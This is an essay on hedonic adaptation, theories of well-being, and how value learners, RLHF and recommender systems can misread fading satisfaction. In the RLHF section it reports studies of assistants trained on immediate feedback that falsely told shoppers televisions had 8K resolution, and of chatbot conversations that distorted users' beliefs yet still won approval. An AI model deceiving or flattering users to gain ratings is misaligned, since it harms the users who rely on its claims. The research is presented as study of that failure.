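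Other explanations are possible. The argument assumes that the exercise changed people's expectations in the second experiment as it had in the first. People may also have raised their ratings because the exercise made it obvious what the researchers had in mind. A rating from 0 to 100 can shift easily, whereas someone who refuses on principle to trade away any of her life will give the same answer before and after. A statistically nonsignificant result also doesn't rule out a modest effect.

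A failure to imagine adaptation doesn't explain patients' own choices as well. Loewenstein and Ubel's team asked people who had a colostomy to imagine having ten years left to live and say how much of that time they would give up for normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months, although their moods were similar to those of people without a colostomy. These patients already knew what life with a colostomy was like, but they could have overestimated how much happier normal health would make them.

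The exercise concerns losses, so applying it to attained goals is an inference. Losing the use of one's legs rules out many activities, and people may want to keep those activities however cheerful they expect to be without them. A new car makes far fewer new activities possible. Someone who remembers how quickly she got used to her last car may well keep it for another five years. Researchers could test this by giving the same exercise to people about to buy a car or apply for a promotion, then asking how much money or overtime they would give up for it.

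### Why doesn't experience correct the error?

Most adults have got used to many new possessions, so they have had plenty of chances to learn to predict how happy a purchase will make them. Meyvis and colleagues think people learn slowly because they misremember their predictions. At the end of the semester, students with a planned purchase recalled predicting a happiness of 7.16 if they made it, but they had predicted 7.99. They recalled predicting 5.48 if they didn't make it, but they had predicted 4.73. Both recalled predictions were closer to how the students now felt than the original ones were, so the error looked smaller than it was.

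The students did learn something. Their belief that an important purchase affects happiness a week later fell from 5.50 to 5.05 on a 7-point scale. It fell by 0.71 points among those who remembered their predictions fairly well and by 0.27 among those who remembered them badly. The link between memory and learning was just short of statistical significance, but an experiment with jellybeans supports it. People predicted how much the taste of one jellybean would depend on the one before it, and then tried them. Those who were then shown their predictions again were better at adjusting their next predictions, which were about ice cream.

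Current mood can distort these memories too. In June 2008, Meyvis and colleagues asked students how happy they had expected to be if Obama became the Democratic candidate. Students listening to cheerful Mozart recalled expecting a happiness of 6.75 on a 9-point scale, while those listening to sombre Mahler recalled 5.54.

Sometimes people misremember the experience instead. Meyvis and colleagues cite a study of cyclists who enjoyed a holiday less than they had expected, but later remembered enjoying it as much as they had expected. People can also remember an experience correctly but fail to apply it elsewhere. For example, someone who knows she got used to her last car can still expect that she won't get used to a new kitchen.

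Experience does change what people expect from their lives as a whole. Bertoni and Corazzini found that people who had been less satisfied than they predicted then predicted less satisfaction for the next five years, and people who had been more satisfied than they predicted then predicted more. But a person can't tell from a disappointing five years which of her choices were responsible. She may expect less from life in general and still expect the next house to make her happy.

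## Does an outcome lose its worth when the feeling fades?

The colostomy patients were already in nearly normal moods, yet they would typically give up 18 of their last 120 months for normal bowel function. Loewenstein and Ubel also cite a 1976 study in which many dialysis patients would give up more than half of their remaining years to have working kidneys again.

If only feelings mattered, these would be bad bargains. A patient who swaps 120 months with a colostomy for 102 months without one breaks even only if each month becomes about 18% better (120/102 = 1.18). A dialysis patient who gives up half of her remaining years needs the other half to be twice as good. But researchers have found only small differences in mood between patients and healthy people. (The colostomy figures are the safer example. The mood data for dialysis come from different patients about thirty years later, and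 treatment in 1976 may have been harder to live with.)

Gains raise the same puzzle. A woman who regains her sight after a cataract operation is delighted for weeks, but a few years later she reads the newspaper without thinking about her eyes. A released prisoner stops noticing that he can open his own front door. Loewenstein and Ubel cite a study in which people reported being happier while shopping for groceries than while looking after their children. Few of these people would say that their sight, freedom or children had become less valuable. Whether they are right depends on what makes an outcome good for someone, which philosophers dispute.

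### Can we trust the trade-offs?

The colostomy figures come from *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), which surveyed 95 current patients and 100 former patients, whose colostomies had been reversed, by post. It also surveyed 567 members of the public online. All three groups were in similar moods. Current patients remembered being much happier before the colostomy than healthy people say they are. Former patients remembered life with a colostomy as dreadful, and their answers implied that it took away twice as much of a life's value as current patients' answers implied. Daniel Kahneman discussed the results in *QALYs versus Experience* (2008), a lecture on measuring health.

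So the 18 months may partly reflect faulty memory, since someone who thinks she used to be happier than she was will give up too much to go back. Kahneman also blames the question, which makes a patient think about her colostomy. She doesn't do that for most of the day, and people exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. He and David Schkade called this the focusing illusion. In their study, Americans wrongly believed that people were happier in California, probably because the question made them think of the weather.

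These errors probably inflate the figure, but nobody has shown that they account for all of it. Some patients may want normal bowel function for reasons that have little to do with their mood.

### Hedonism: only feelings count

Hedonism is the theory that a life is good for someone only to the extent that it feels good. On this view, a gain loses worth as the pleasure it brings fades. In the pay-rise model, the rise's worth falls from 10 to 2.

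A hedonist can still explain why sight is valuable to someone who never thinks about her eyes. Sight lets her enjoy films and faces, and it spares her the misery of going blind. But the misery of losing something is a better reason to keep it than to seek it. If the employee loses her rise after getting used to it, her satisfaction is −8, then −4, then −2 and so on, which adds up to −16, but she could not have suffered this loss if she had never got the rise.

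Hedonism also has a good explanation of why faded gains still seem valuable. Kahneman describes a study in which Norbert Schwarz asked American drivers how much pleasure they got from their cars. Their answers correlated at 0.35 with the cars' value. But when Schwarz asked how much they had enjoyed that morning's commute, the correlation was zero, presumably because they had been thinking about traffic or work while driving. A hedonist can say that an expensive car adds nothing to the commute, and that its owner believes otherwise only when someone asks her about the car.

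The main objection is that people can feel fine in terrible circumstances. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagines a poor, exploited, overworked and ill person whom religion or propaganda has made satisfied. It is hard to believe that this person is doing well. Loewenstein and Ubel argue similarly that a government that counted only moods would have little reason to prevent spinal injuries, because most people with paraplegia largely adapt.

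People also seem to care about things that hardly affect their total happiness. Loewenstein and others asked people to compare two patients who died at 70 after a month in intensive care. One spent the month in pain, with no control over daily surroundings, no say in treatment and no support for the family. The other's month was better in all these ways. People then shortened the second patient's life until the two lives seemed equally good. The median cut was 8.3 months, although the better care lasted only 30 days. If a month with good care is worth as much as a healthy month, the bad month would have to be about seven times as bad as a healthy month is good to justify that cut by feelings alone. The focusing illusion may have exaggerated this result too, since the task made people think about dying.

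### Desire theories: getting what one wants

According to desire theories, an outcome is good for a person if she wants it and it happens. She doesn't have to feel satisfied, or even know that it has happened. The employee still wants her higher salary, so it is still good for her, even if she rarely thinks about it.

Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* presents what may be the best argument for this view, an argument from the philosopher Peter Railton. It is hard to believe that we can benefit someone by giving her things that don't appeal to her and never will. Desire theories account for this by holding that a person's own attitudes determine what is good for her.

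Most desire theorists count only what a person wants for its own sake. In Heathwood's example, a woman wants snow in the mountains because she is going skiing. It snows, but she has had to cancel her trip, so the snow does her no good. Similarly, if the employee wanted more money only because she thought it would make her happier, getting it has no worth of its own on this view. The worth of her pay rise then fades with the feeling under both desire theory and hedonism.

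Desire theories face a harder question when someone stops wanting a thing at about the time she gets it. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (Choo, 2025) compares two cases. Gary wants to live in Japan at 21 and loses interest in his late twenties, but his employer sends him there at 30. Helen sings karaoke at university without caring how well she sings, but at 50 she wants to have sung well, and she did. The table shows when each benefits under different versions of desire theory.

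| View | Gary | Helen |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit comes when one has the desire | At 21 | At 50 |
| Benefit comes when the desired thing happens | At 30 | At university |
| Benefit comes at the later of the two times | At 30 | At 50 |
| Benefit belongs to both times together, but to neither alone | 21 and 30 | University and 50 |
| Benefit requires both at once (concurrentism) | Never | Never |
| Choo's view | Never | At 50 |

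Choo thinks it is obvious that Gary gains nothing from getting what he no longer wants, and that Helen does gain. Bruckner disagrees about cases like Gary's. In *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, he argues that someone who wanted fame yesterday and becomes famous today is better off for it, even if she no longer wants fame.

Under concurrentism, people benefit little from reaching a goal that immediately loses its appeal. Suppose an employee works for three years towards a promotion and stops wanting it the week after she gets it. She benefits for only a week. Even hedonism counts whatever pleasure remains after that. But on Choo's view, the marathon runner benefits at 50 if she still wants to have run a marathon in under three hours, even if the memory no longer excites her.

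But people who stop striving for something usually still want it. The employee already has her pay rise, so she no longer works to get it, but she would be furious to lose it. If wanting something includes preferring to keep it, most attained goals continue to satisfy a desire. Forrester, in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, adds that the person must be aware of having what she wants. The employee presumably is, since she knows what she earns.

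Her desire to keep the rise may still rest on a mistake, because people overestimate how long a loss will hurt. Some desire theorists therefore count only what a person would want if she knew and vividly appreciated all the facts, including how quickly she would adapt. The adaptation exercise was a rough attempt to give people some of those facts, and it didn't noticeably change what they would sacrifice to avoid a disability.

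### Objective theories: what a person has or can do

Objective theories hold that some things are good for people whatever their attitude to them. Amartya Sen's capability approach, which measures people's lives by what they are able to do and be, is especially relevant to fading satisfaction. *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen, 1983) uses the example of a bicycle, which provides transport. This gives its owner the ability to get about, and getting about may give her pleasure.

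Sen argues that a bicycle raises its owner's standard of living by giving her the ability to get around. Owning the bicycle isn't enough, since a disabled owner may not be able to ride it. Pleasure isn't the right measure either, because a cheerful person who can't get around may be happy just looking at rainbows. If the owner no longer enjoys riding after a year, the bicycle still gives her the same ability to get to work.

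Loewenstein and Ubel point out that illness limits what dialysis patients can do, which explains how these patients can be cheerful and still want new kidneys.

Sen counts happiness as valuable too, but not as the only valuable thing. So on his view, the bicycle did its owner slightly more good in the first month, when she also enjoyed it. He also suggests a way to compare lives without deciding how much happiness is worth relative to other goods. If one life has more of something valuable and no less of anything else, it is better. If a Latin American family's satisfaction with life has fallen all the way back to where it was before they got their new house, they are still better off, because they now have a dry floor. The comparison is harder when a gain comes with a loss, as with the promoted workers whose mental health got worse.

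The main objection is Railton's point about things people don't care about. If someone hates cycling and lives next door to her office, it is odd to insist that being able to cycle to work benefits her. Somebody also has to decide which abilities matter. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, defends a list of central capabilities and accepts that this means setting aside some of people's actual preferences.

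The capability approach also doesn't imply that every gain keeps its worth after the feeling fades. A second guest room may not let a family do anything new. A gain can also become less useful over time, even if the gain itself doesn't change. Sen points out that when most families in a society own cars, public transport may be poor, so a family needs a car just to get about as well as before. If that happens in the years after a pay rise, the extra money adds less to what the employee can do. Her satisfaction could then fall because her circumstances have got worse, not because she has adapted.

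The table compares what the pay rise is worth under each theory. To make the theories comparable, each starts from an assumed value of 10 when the rise arrives.

| Theory | On arrival | After four periods | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 10 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Desire theory, if she wants it as much as ever for its own sake | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Concurrentism, if she stops wanting it after one period | 10 | 0 | 0 |
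| Capability approach, if it still lets her do the same things (leaving out happiness) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The theories differ less about many real cases than the table suggests. If someone buys a faster car only for the thrill, and it takes her nowhere the old one couldn't, all three imply that most of its worth is lost when the thrill fades. All three also imply that restored sight remains very valuable. They differ most about gains that people still want but rarely notice, such as a higher salary or a better house.

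### Contentment with little, discontent with much

Desires, like feelings, can adapt. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* defines adaptive preferences as those people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities, typically by wanting only what they can probably get. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour, and objected that such preferences aren't autonomous. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* applies the idea to young people who had rejected higher education. A teenager who says university is pointless may have come to that view by thinking it over or by giving up hope of getting in.

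Sen objects that satisfaction can be poor evidence that a person's life is going well. Very poor or oppressed people may not dare to want much, because they expect to be disappointed, so they may be satisfied with very little. Some of the Latin American families were satisfied with their quality of life even before they got new houses, but this is weak evidence that a dirt floor is good enough.

The colostomy patients are different because their preferences haven't adapted along with their moods. So someone's cheerfulness doesn't show that she no longer wants anything better. But contentment isn't always misleading. A cheerful patient knows more about living with a colostomy than a healthy person who dreads it, and Breakey notes that few writers would ignore adaptive preferences altogether.

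If a poor person's contentment is weak evidence that they have enough, a rich person's discontent might also be weak evidence that what they have is worth little. Sen suggests this when he says that "a grumbling rich man" may be less happy than a contented peasant, but that their happiness doesn't settle who has the higher standard of living. The pay-rise model supports him up to a point. A peasant whose circumstances and reference level are both 0 has a satisfaction of 0, while a rich man for whom both are 10 has a satisfaction of 2, or 0 if w = 0, so the difference in how they feel reveals little or nothing about the difference in what they have.

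However, Sen's reason for distrusting the poor person's contentment doesn't apply to the rich man's discontent, because nothing stops a rich man from wanting his third sports car. He has driven it, so if it bores him, that is fairly good evidence that it does little for him. His lack of pleasure in clean water is much weaker evidence, because he has never had to live without it. The mirror claim is therefore most convincing for things whose absence people have forgotten or never experienced. Even then, it shows only that discontent is a poor guide to a thing's value, so we need some other reason to think the thing is valuable.

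### What should a government measure?

Governments face this dispute when they decide what to pay for. In Britain, decisions about new medicines draw on surveys that ask members of the public how much time or money they would give up to avoid an illness. These surveys measure decision utility, and Kahneman argues that they mostly capture fear, so a healthy person's answer about blindness reflects how much the prospect frightens her. In *Objective happiness* (1999), he argued that people often judge a condition by how it would feel to enter it, and so ignore adaptation.

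He proposed that governments instead use experienced utility, which can show when people's choices make them worse off. It can also be used to compare a person's well-being before and after her preferences change, for instance when she becomes addicted to a drug.

Kahneman and his colleagues later measured experienced utility by asking people to go through a day episode by episode and say how they felt in each. American women spent about 18% of their time in episodes where their strongest feeling was negative. The 10% of people who had the most such time accounted for about 40% of it. Kahneman concluded that a government that wants to reduce suffering should start with depression and chronic pain. He thinks people don't adapt to these because they can't stop attending to them.

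By 2007, however, he no longer believed experienced utility was enough. In the lecture he argued for a "hybrid model", in which both people's feelings and their judgements of their lives matter. The two correlate at only about 0.4, and he reported that feelings seem to adapt sooner than life satisfaction does. He had no formula for combining them and thought policymakers should decide openly how to do so.

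Loewenstein and Ubel also conclude that neither decision utility nor experienced utility is enough on its own. Choices reflect people's mistakes, and moods leave out things people reasonably care about, such as meaning and what they are able to do. For personal decisions, they would tell people how each option is likely to feel and then let them choose. For public decisions, they suggest informing a random sample of citizens about the research on experienced utility and giving them time to discuss it.

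Their own evidence shows how hard it is to inform people well enough. In one study, people chose between two operations for colon cancer, each of which cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the other 20% died. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with one of four complications, such as a colostomy or a wound that took a year to heal. More than 90% of people said they would rather have any of the complications than die, yet most chose the first operation. Ubel and others tried to correct this error, but people resisted.

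Legal scholars have raised a related problem with happiness data. In *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, Adler (2013) points out that people have preferences about things outside their own minds, so well-being surveys are poor evidence of whether those preferences are satisfied. Swedloff (2014) argues that scholars can't use happiness data to reform the law until they work out how the data relate to fuller definitions of well-being.

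Suppose a minister is deciding whether to pay for more $1,000 houses like those in Latin America, and families' satisfaction returns completely to its old level after three years. A hedonist would tell the minister to count the three years of extra satisfaction and any later misery the houses prevent. If treating depression would improve people's feelings more at the same cost, the hedonist would tell the minister to pay for that instead.

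A desire theorist would find out whether families who have lived in the houses for three years still want them, and what they would give up to keep them. Since people tend to overvalue what they have, the minister should also ask families who are still waiting, after telling them that the pleasure will probably fade. A capability theorist would check whether the houses still keep out the rain and whether the families are healthier or can do more. If so, the families' lost enthusiasm would be no reason to stop building.

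Loewenstein and Ubel would put all this information to a group of citizens. Kahneman would give the minister separate figures for people's feelings and their judgements, and let the minister weigh them. He doubts that asking the public a single question can settle the trade-off, but a group with weeks to discuss the evidence might do better than survey respondents.

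## What can a value learner infer from choices and ratings?

A value learner, such as a shopping assistant or a podcast recommender, usually has to infer from people's choices and ratings what a gain is worth when the satisfaction it brings fades. In such cases, the choices can favour one option and the ratings another.

### One choice, three explanations

Suppose the employee's company lets her choose between the pay rise (option A) and a free afternoon every week (option B). The rise feels like 10 at first and fades towards 2, as before. The free afternoon feels like a steady 3, on the assumption that she never gets used to it. Over n periods, the totals are

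A: 2n + 16·(1 − 0.5^n)

B: 3n

| Periods so far | A in the latest period | B in the latest period | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 23 | 12 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 25.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3 | 36.0 | 30 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 3 | 48.0 | 48 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 3 | 76.0 | 90 |

A feels better than B for the first three periods, equally good in the fourth, and worse from the fifth on. But A's early lead is so large that B's total takes 16 periods to catch up.

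She will have whichever option she picks for 30 periods, and she picks A. At least three explanations fit:

- She has a short horizon. If she counts only the first five periods, A wins by 25.5 to 15, and any horizon of up to 15 periods gives the same choice. So does steady impatience, if each period matters to her less than about 93% as much as the one before.
- Her forecast ignores adaptation. She counts all 30 periods but expects A to feel like 10 throughout, so she compares 300 with 90. A much smaller error would be enough. With a projection bias of only α = 1/8, she would expect A to stay above 3 for good.
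- She values A for more than how it feels. She knows it will fade, but she wants the money to support her parents. Since feelings favour B by 14 over the 30 periods, this only has to be worth about half a unit per period.

A helpful assistant would tell her about adaptation before she next chooses if her forecast is wrong. But if she is supporting her parents, steering her towards the free afternoon would do her a disservice.

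### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and learns the behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work alongside its older counterpart in economics. The largest published application they know of estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

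Methods that infer values from choices usually assume that people tend to choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. If 80% of employees choose A over B, then under this assumption A is worth 1.39 more than B (the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2), measured in units of the randomness in people's choices. An option's worth here is the total of everything people expect from it over time, so it can't show how the satisfaction is spread over that time.

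Suppose the employee forecasts perfectly, expects her choice to last indefinitely, and gives each period 0.9 times the weight of the one before. A is then worth 2/(1 − 0.9) + 8/(1 − 0.9·0.5), or about 34.5, the same as a steady 3.45 per period. If she can't switch later, she would make the same choice whether her satisfaction with A faded or stayed at 3.45.

Rawat and Rust describe behaviour as the result of what people find rewarding, what they believe will happen, and how much they discount the future. These match the three explanations of the employee's choice. By their count, a problem with five situations and two possible actions in each has 56 unknown numbers, and people's choices reveal only five.

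Researchers often deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct and that the discount rate is known. When a gain fades, these assumptions rule out two explanations for the employee's choice before anyone looks at the data: that her forecast was mistaken, and that her horizon was unexpectedly short. The learner then has to conclude that whatever she chooses is what she finds rewarding.

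If we know what someone wants, we can sometimes infer their beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed they wanted to win the game, and used their serves to infer how they thought each kind of serve affected their chances. This is harder to do with an employee's pay rise, because nobody can be that sure what the employee wants from it.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

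Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They treat behaviour as the output of a "planner", which contains all of a person's reasoning and biases and turns her reward function into actions:

behaviour = planner(reward function)

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Here are three accounts of the employee that fit everything she does:

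- She is perfectly rational, and the only thing she wants is to do exactly what she does.
- She wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- She wants the opposite of what she does and always picks the worst option.

Watching her in more situations doesn't help, since each account can fit her behaviour in all of them.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude these silly accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account, and found that the silly ones are among the simplest because they need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account also has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much more irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so a learner can't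 even use simplicity to tell whether the employee likes money or hates it.

The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that realistic accounts are always longer is a conjecture. But the employee's case doesn't depend on either, because all three explanations of her choice are realistic and none is obviously simpler than the others.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which it can't get from observation alone. People often agree about each other's mistakes, which suggests they share such assumptions. Asking the employee doesn't avoid the problem entirely, since her answers are also behaviour. A learner that takes her forecast as an honest report is still making an assumption, though a fairly safe one.

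### Building the mistakes into the model

A learner can instead include specific mistakes among its possible explanations for a choice. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this with cartoon characters looking for lunch. Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another branch of the doughnut shop is closer to where she started, so her route is odd if she wanted doughnuts all along. Perhaps she wanted the café and gave in to temptation, or perhaps she didn't know about the nearer branch.

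Their program takes many combinations of preferences, beliefs and discounting, and calculates how probable each is given the route. Each restaurant has an immediate and a delayed utility, so the program can represent food that is tempting now but less satisfying later. In one test, a character chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. A program that didn't allow for temptation inferred that the character preferred doughnuts.

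The agreement shows that the program reasons somewhat like people do, but not that the program or the people were right, because the character was invented and both were close to evenly split.

Someone could add adaptation to a program like this. But if the three explanations of the employee's choice start out equally likely, and each gives her a 90% chance of picking A, they will still be equally likely after she picks it, and after a thousand more choices of the same kind.

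If she has a short horizon and counts only five periods, she will choose A whether it later settles at 2 or at −20, so her choice contains no information about the later periods. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a broader version of this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Unless people discount the future by the same proportion in every period, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to work out what they should do.

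Such people can also make a plan and then abandon it. In Skalse and Abate's example, a person gets a reward of −1 for joining a gym, −16 for exercising and 30 from the benefits, and a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its size. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. After joining, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. A learner has to decide which of these choices represents her preferences, and it can't tell from her behaviour alone.

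Later work has tried to learn people's errors from data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier studies of this kind assumed that how a person behaves stays fixed over time. That is a poor assumption for someone who has noticed their satisfaction with one pay rise fade and is deciding whether to work for another.

A value learner can also mistake people's errors for preferences. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) studies simulated drivers with limited attention. A standard learner assumes that drivers notice everything, so it can try to explain why they drive over ice by adding a reward for doing so. Similarly, a learner that assumes the employee foresaw that her satisfaction would fade may conclude that she highly values money for its own sake.

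### What a rating measures depends on when it is given

A rating given before an outcome is a forecast. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about the comparisons people make to help train language models. Someone who prefers one unfinished answer to another is guessing how each will turn out.

A rating given just after an outcome measures the first reaction, and one given years later measures what remains after adaptation. The person may also be using the scale more strictly by the time of the later rating. The employee would rate A and B 10 and 3 on arrival, 3 and 3 after three periods, and about 2 and 3 after nine.

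A late rating can be just as misleading as an early one. By the tenth period, the employee rates A below B, although A has given her 36 units of satisfaction and B would have given her 30. A learner that used only late ratings would recommend B even to someone retiring in ten periods.

If adaptation is complete, late ratings are useless for comparing options. Curmei and colleagues describe a recommender system's user whose enjoyment returns to her own baseline whatever the system shows her. If the system waits long enough before asking her for a rating, her answer will reflect only that baseline, whatever it recommended.

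### Feedback in hindsight

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. They usually judge an answer straight away, before acting on it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate feedback rewards a model for making people too optimistic. They trained shopping assistants that could see each product's features when the customer couldn't. A larger language model played the customers and judged the conversations. In the standard version, it judged each conversation as soon as it ended. In the hindsight version, it did so only after the simulated customer had decided whether to buy and found out whether the product met her needs. As training with immediate feedback went on, customers' satisfaction rose while the quality of their purchases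 fell. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer had asked for.

The researchers then tested the trained assistants on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and decided whether to buy a product after talking to one of the assistants. People rated the assistant from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met the requirement, and buyers could then return it. The researchers scored true utility as −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

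| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so anyone who collected only those would have missed the difference. Ratings given in hindsight work well against false promises because the assistant can't raise them by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues show that this advantage holds even when the simulated outcomes are imperfect, as long as what the assistant tells the customer can't influence those outcomes.

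The experiment didn't test adaptation, because people learned about the outcome in the same session and nobody lived with a television. If developers waited two years for the second rating, they would catch more broken promises, but the raters would also have got used to what they bought. The employee would rate her pay rise at about 2 even if everything the assistant told her about it was true. A model trained on her rating might learn to undervalue lasting improvements that people stop noticing, such as restored eyesight.

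Simulating the two years instead would help only if the simulator accurately modeled how people adapt. A language model trained on people's writing might reproduce their forecasting errors.

Studies with a real delay between ratings have so far used short ones. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed eight people for two weeks as they used chatbots in everyday life. They rated 71 conversations at the time and again an average of 44 hours later, when an email on a related subject triggered a reminder. They changed their trust rating for 40 conversations, lowering it for 32. Of the five measures, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and with eight participants this is weak evidence.

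Their reasons had little to do with adaptation. One had told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what a chatbot said, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Another said that the repeated questions had made her more critical of the chatbot's flattery, so the study itself may have caused some of the drop in ratings. A learner that attributed every drop to hedonic adaptation would misread cases like these, where people had found out that the answer was wrong.

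Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a related problem in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or replacing their judgement were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted for them later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The researchers note that the approval might show a weakness of short-term feedback, or that people genuinely like to defer to an AI. As with the employee, the thumbs-up could reflect either a mistake or a preference.

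### Learning from what people come back to

Designers of recommender systems have more experience with delayed feedback, because companies can see whether people return. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, 2025) describes a podcast recommender designed to suggest shows that people will keep listening to over two months. Waiting two months for every result would make learning very slow, so the system predicts the final outcome from the listening data so far and updates the prediction as more data arrives. In a randomised test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, it did better than systems that used only early signals or only the final result.

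Early signals can mislead a value learner when pleasures fade at different speeds. In the pay-rise model, a gain that fades slowly but completely can match or exceed the employee's rise in the first four ratings. A system could learn to tell the two apart only if they differed in something else it could observe.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) uses return visits to saved items on Pinterest and reports better long-term retention in an experiment with 24 million users. Returning to something after its novelty has worn off is better evidence that a person values it than the first click. But people can return out of habit to things they no longer enjoy, just as they can want something without liking it. Curmei and colleagues give an example in which measures of engagement and variety don't show how well a recommender serves people whose preferences change.

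Asking people what they want, as well as watching what they do, may help. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), researchers showed young adults a mock feed of eight posts and had them divide ten coins among the posts based on what they wanted to see more of. The researchers looked for people who engaged with low-quality news but gave it one coin or none. Such a gap might mean that people click on things they don't value, or that their coins reflect the sort of person they would like to be.

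*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers should train AI systems for long-term well-being instead of immediate satisfaction. Late ratings would be an obvious source of data, but they can also reflect changes in people's aims. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that users' goals can shift considerably over months, and that most methods for evaluating and training language models ignore this. If the employee's parents no longer need her money, she may rate the rise lower even without adaptation or a broken promise.

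### Data that would separate the explanations

The three explanations of the employee's choice make different predictions about what else she would say or do. In the table, her short horizon is five periods, and the money for her parents is worth an extra 2 units per period.

| Evidence | Short horizon | Forecast ignores adaptation | Values A beyond its feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A, recorded before she chooses | Fades to about 2 | Stays at 10 | Fades to about 2 |
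| Later ratings of how A feels | Match her forecast | Fall well below it | Match her forecast |
| Choice after she learns how A fades | A | B | A |
| Choice between a steady 5 for 5 periods and a steady 3 for 30 | The steady 5 | The steady 3 | The steady 3 |
| Painless swap of A for B once she is used to A | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

Researchers have to record the forecast before the choice, because people misremember their predictions. They should then collect ratings at several dates, ideally with reports of momentary feelings, to see how satisfaction declines over time and to partly check whether the person has started rating the same feelings lower.

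Telling her about adaptation is the most direct test of a mistaken forecast. The closest existing experiment is Loewenstein and Ubel's adaptation exercise, which didn't noticeably change what people would sacrifice to avoid a disability. That result may not hold for a pay rise. She also might not believe what she is told, so researchers should ask for a new forecast before she chooses again. If she still picks A while predicting that it will fade to 2, a mistaken forecast no longer explains her choice well.

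Neither the steady 5 nor the steady 3 fades, so her choice between them measures her horizon without involving adaptation. This method works only if she looks equally far ahead in both decisions. Rawat and Rust describe a mathematical result with the same logic. Under certain assumptions, observing someone in two sufficiently different environments reveals her rewards, apart from a constant.

Her willingness to give A up is harder to interpret, because real swaps usually hurt. Once she is used to the rise, losing it makes her feel worse by about 16 units in total. By then, B gives her only 1 unit more per period than A, so even if she cares only about feelings and forecasts them perfectly, she should swap only if more than 16 periods remain. If she refuses, any of the three explanations could still be right. If she gives up the rise willingly, she probably doesn't value it much beyond how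 it feels.

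## How should fading satisfaction enter a learned reward function?

Suppose a value learner knows exactly why the employee chose the pay rise and how her satisfaction with it will fade. It still has to turn that knowledge into a reward function, and an agent will treat her differently depending on which of these it maximises:

- A fixed value gives the rise the same score in every period.
- Present feeling scores the rise by how satisfied she is with it now.
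- A tracked standard scores her salary together with her reference level, which the learner can't observe and has to estimate from her history.
- An endorsed value adds whatever the rise is worth to her beyond how it feels, with a weight the learner is unsure about.
- Satisfaction as a signal uses her feelings as evidence about her situation, but leaves the fading part out of the score.

The table applies each of them to her choice between the pay rise and a free afternoon every week. The afternoon feels like a steady 3 per period, so it scores 15 over five periods and 90 over thirty. For the pay rise, the fixed value is her first reaction of 10, the present feeling is the 2 she reports after adapting, and the endorsed value is an extra 2 per period because she supports her parents.

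| Reward function | Rise, 5 periods | Rise, 30 periods | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | 50 | 300 | The rise, both times |
| Present feeling | 10 | 60 | The afternoon, both times |
| Tracked standard | 25.5 | 76 | The rise for 5, the afternoon for 30 |
| Tracked standard plus endorsed value | 35.5 | 136 | The rise, both times |
| Satisfaction as a signal | 10 | 60 | The afternoon, both times |

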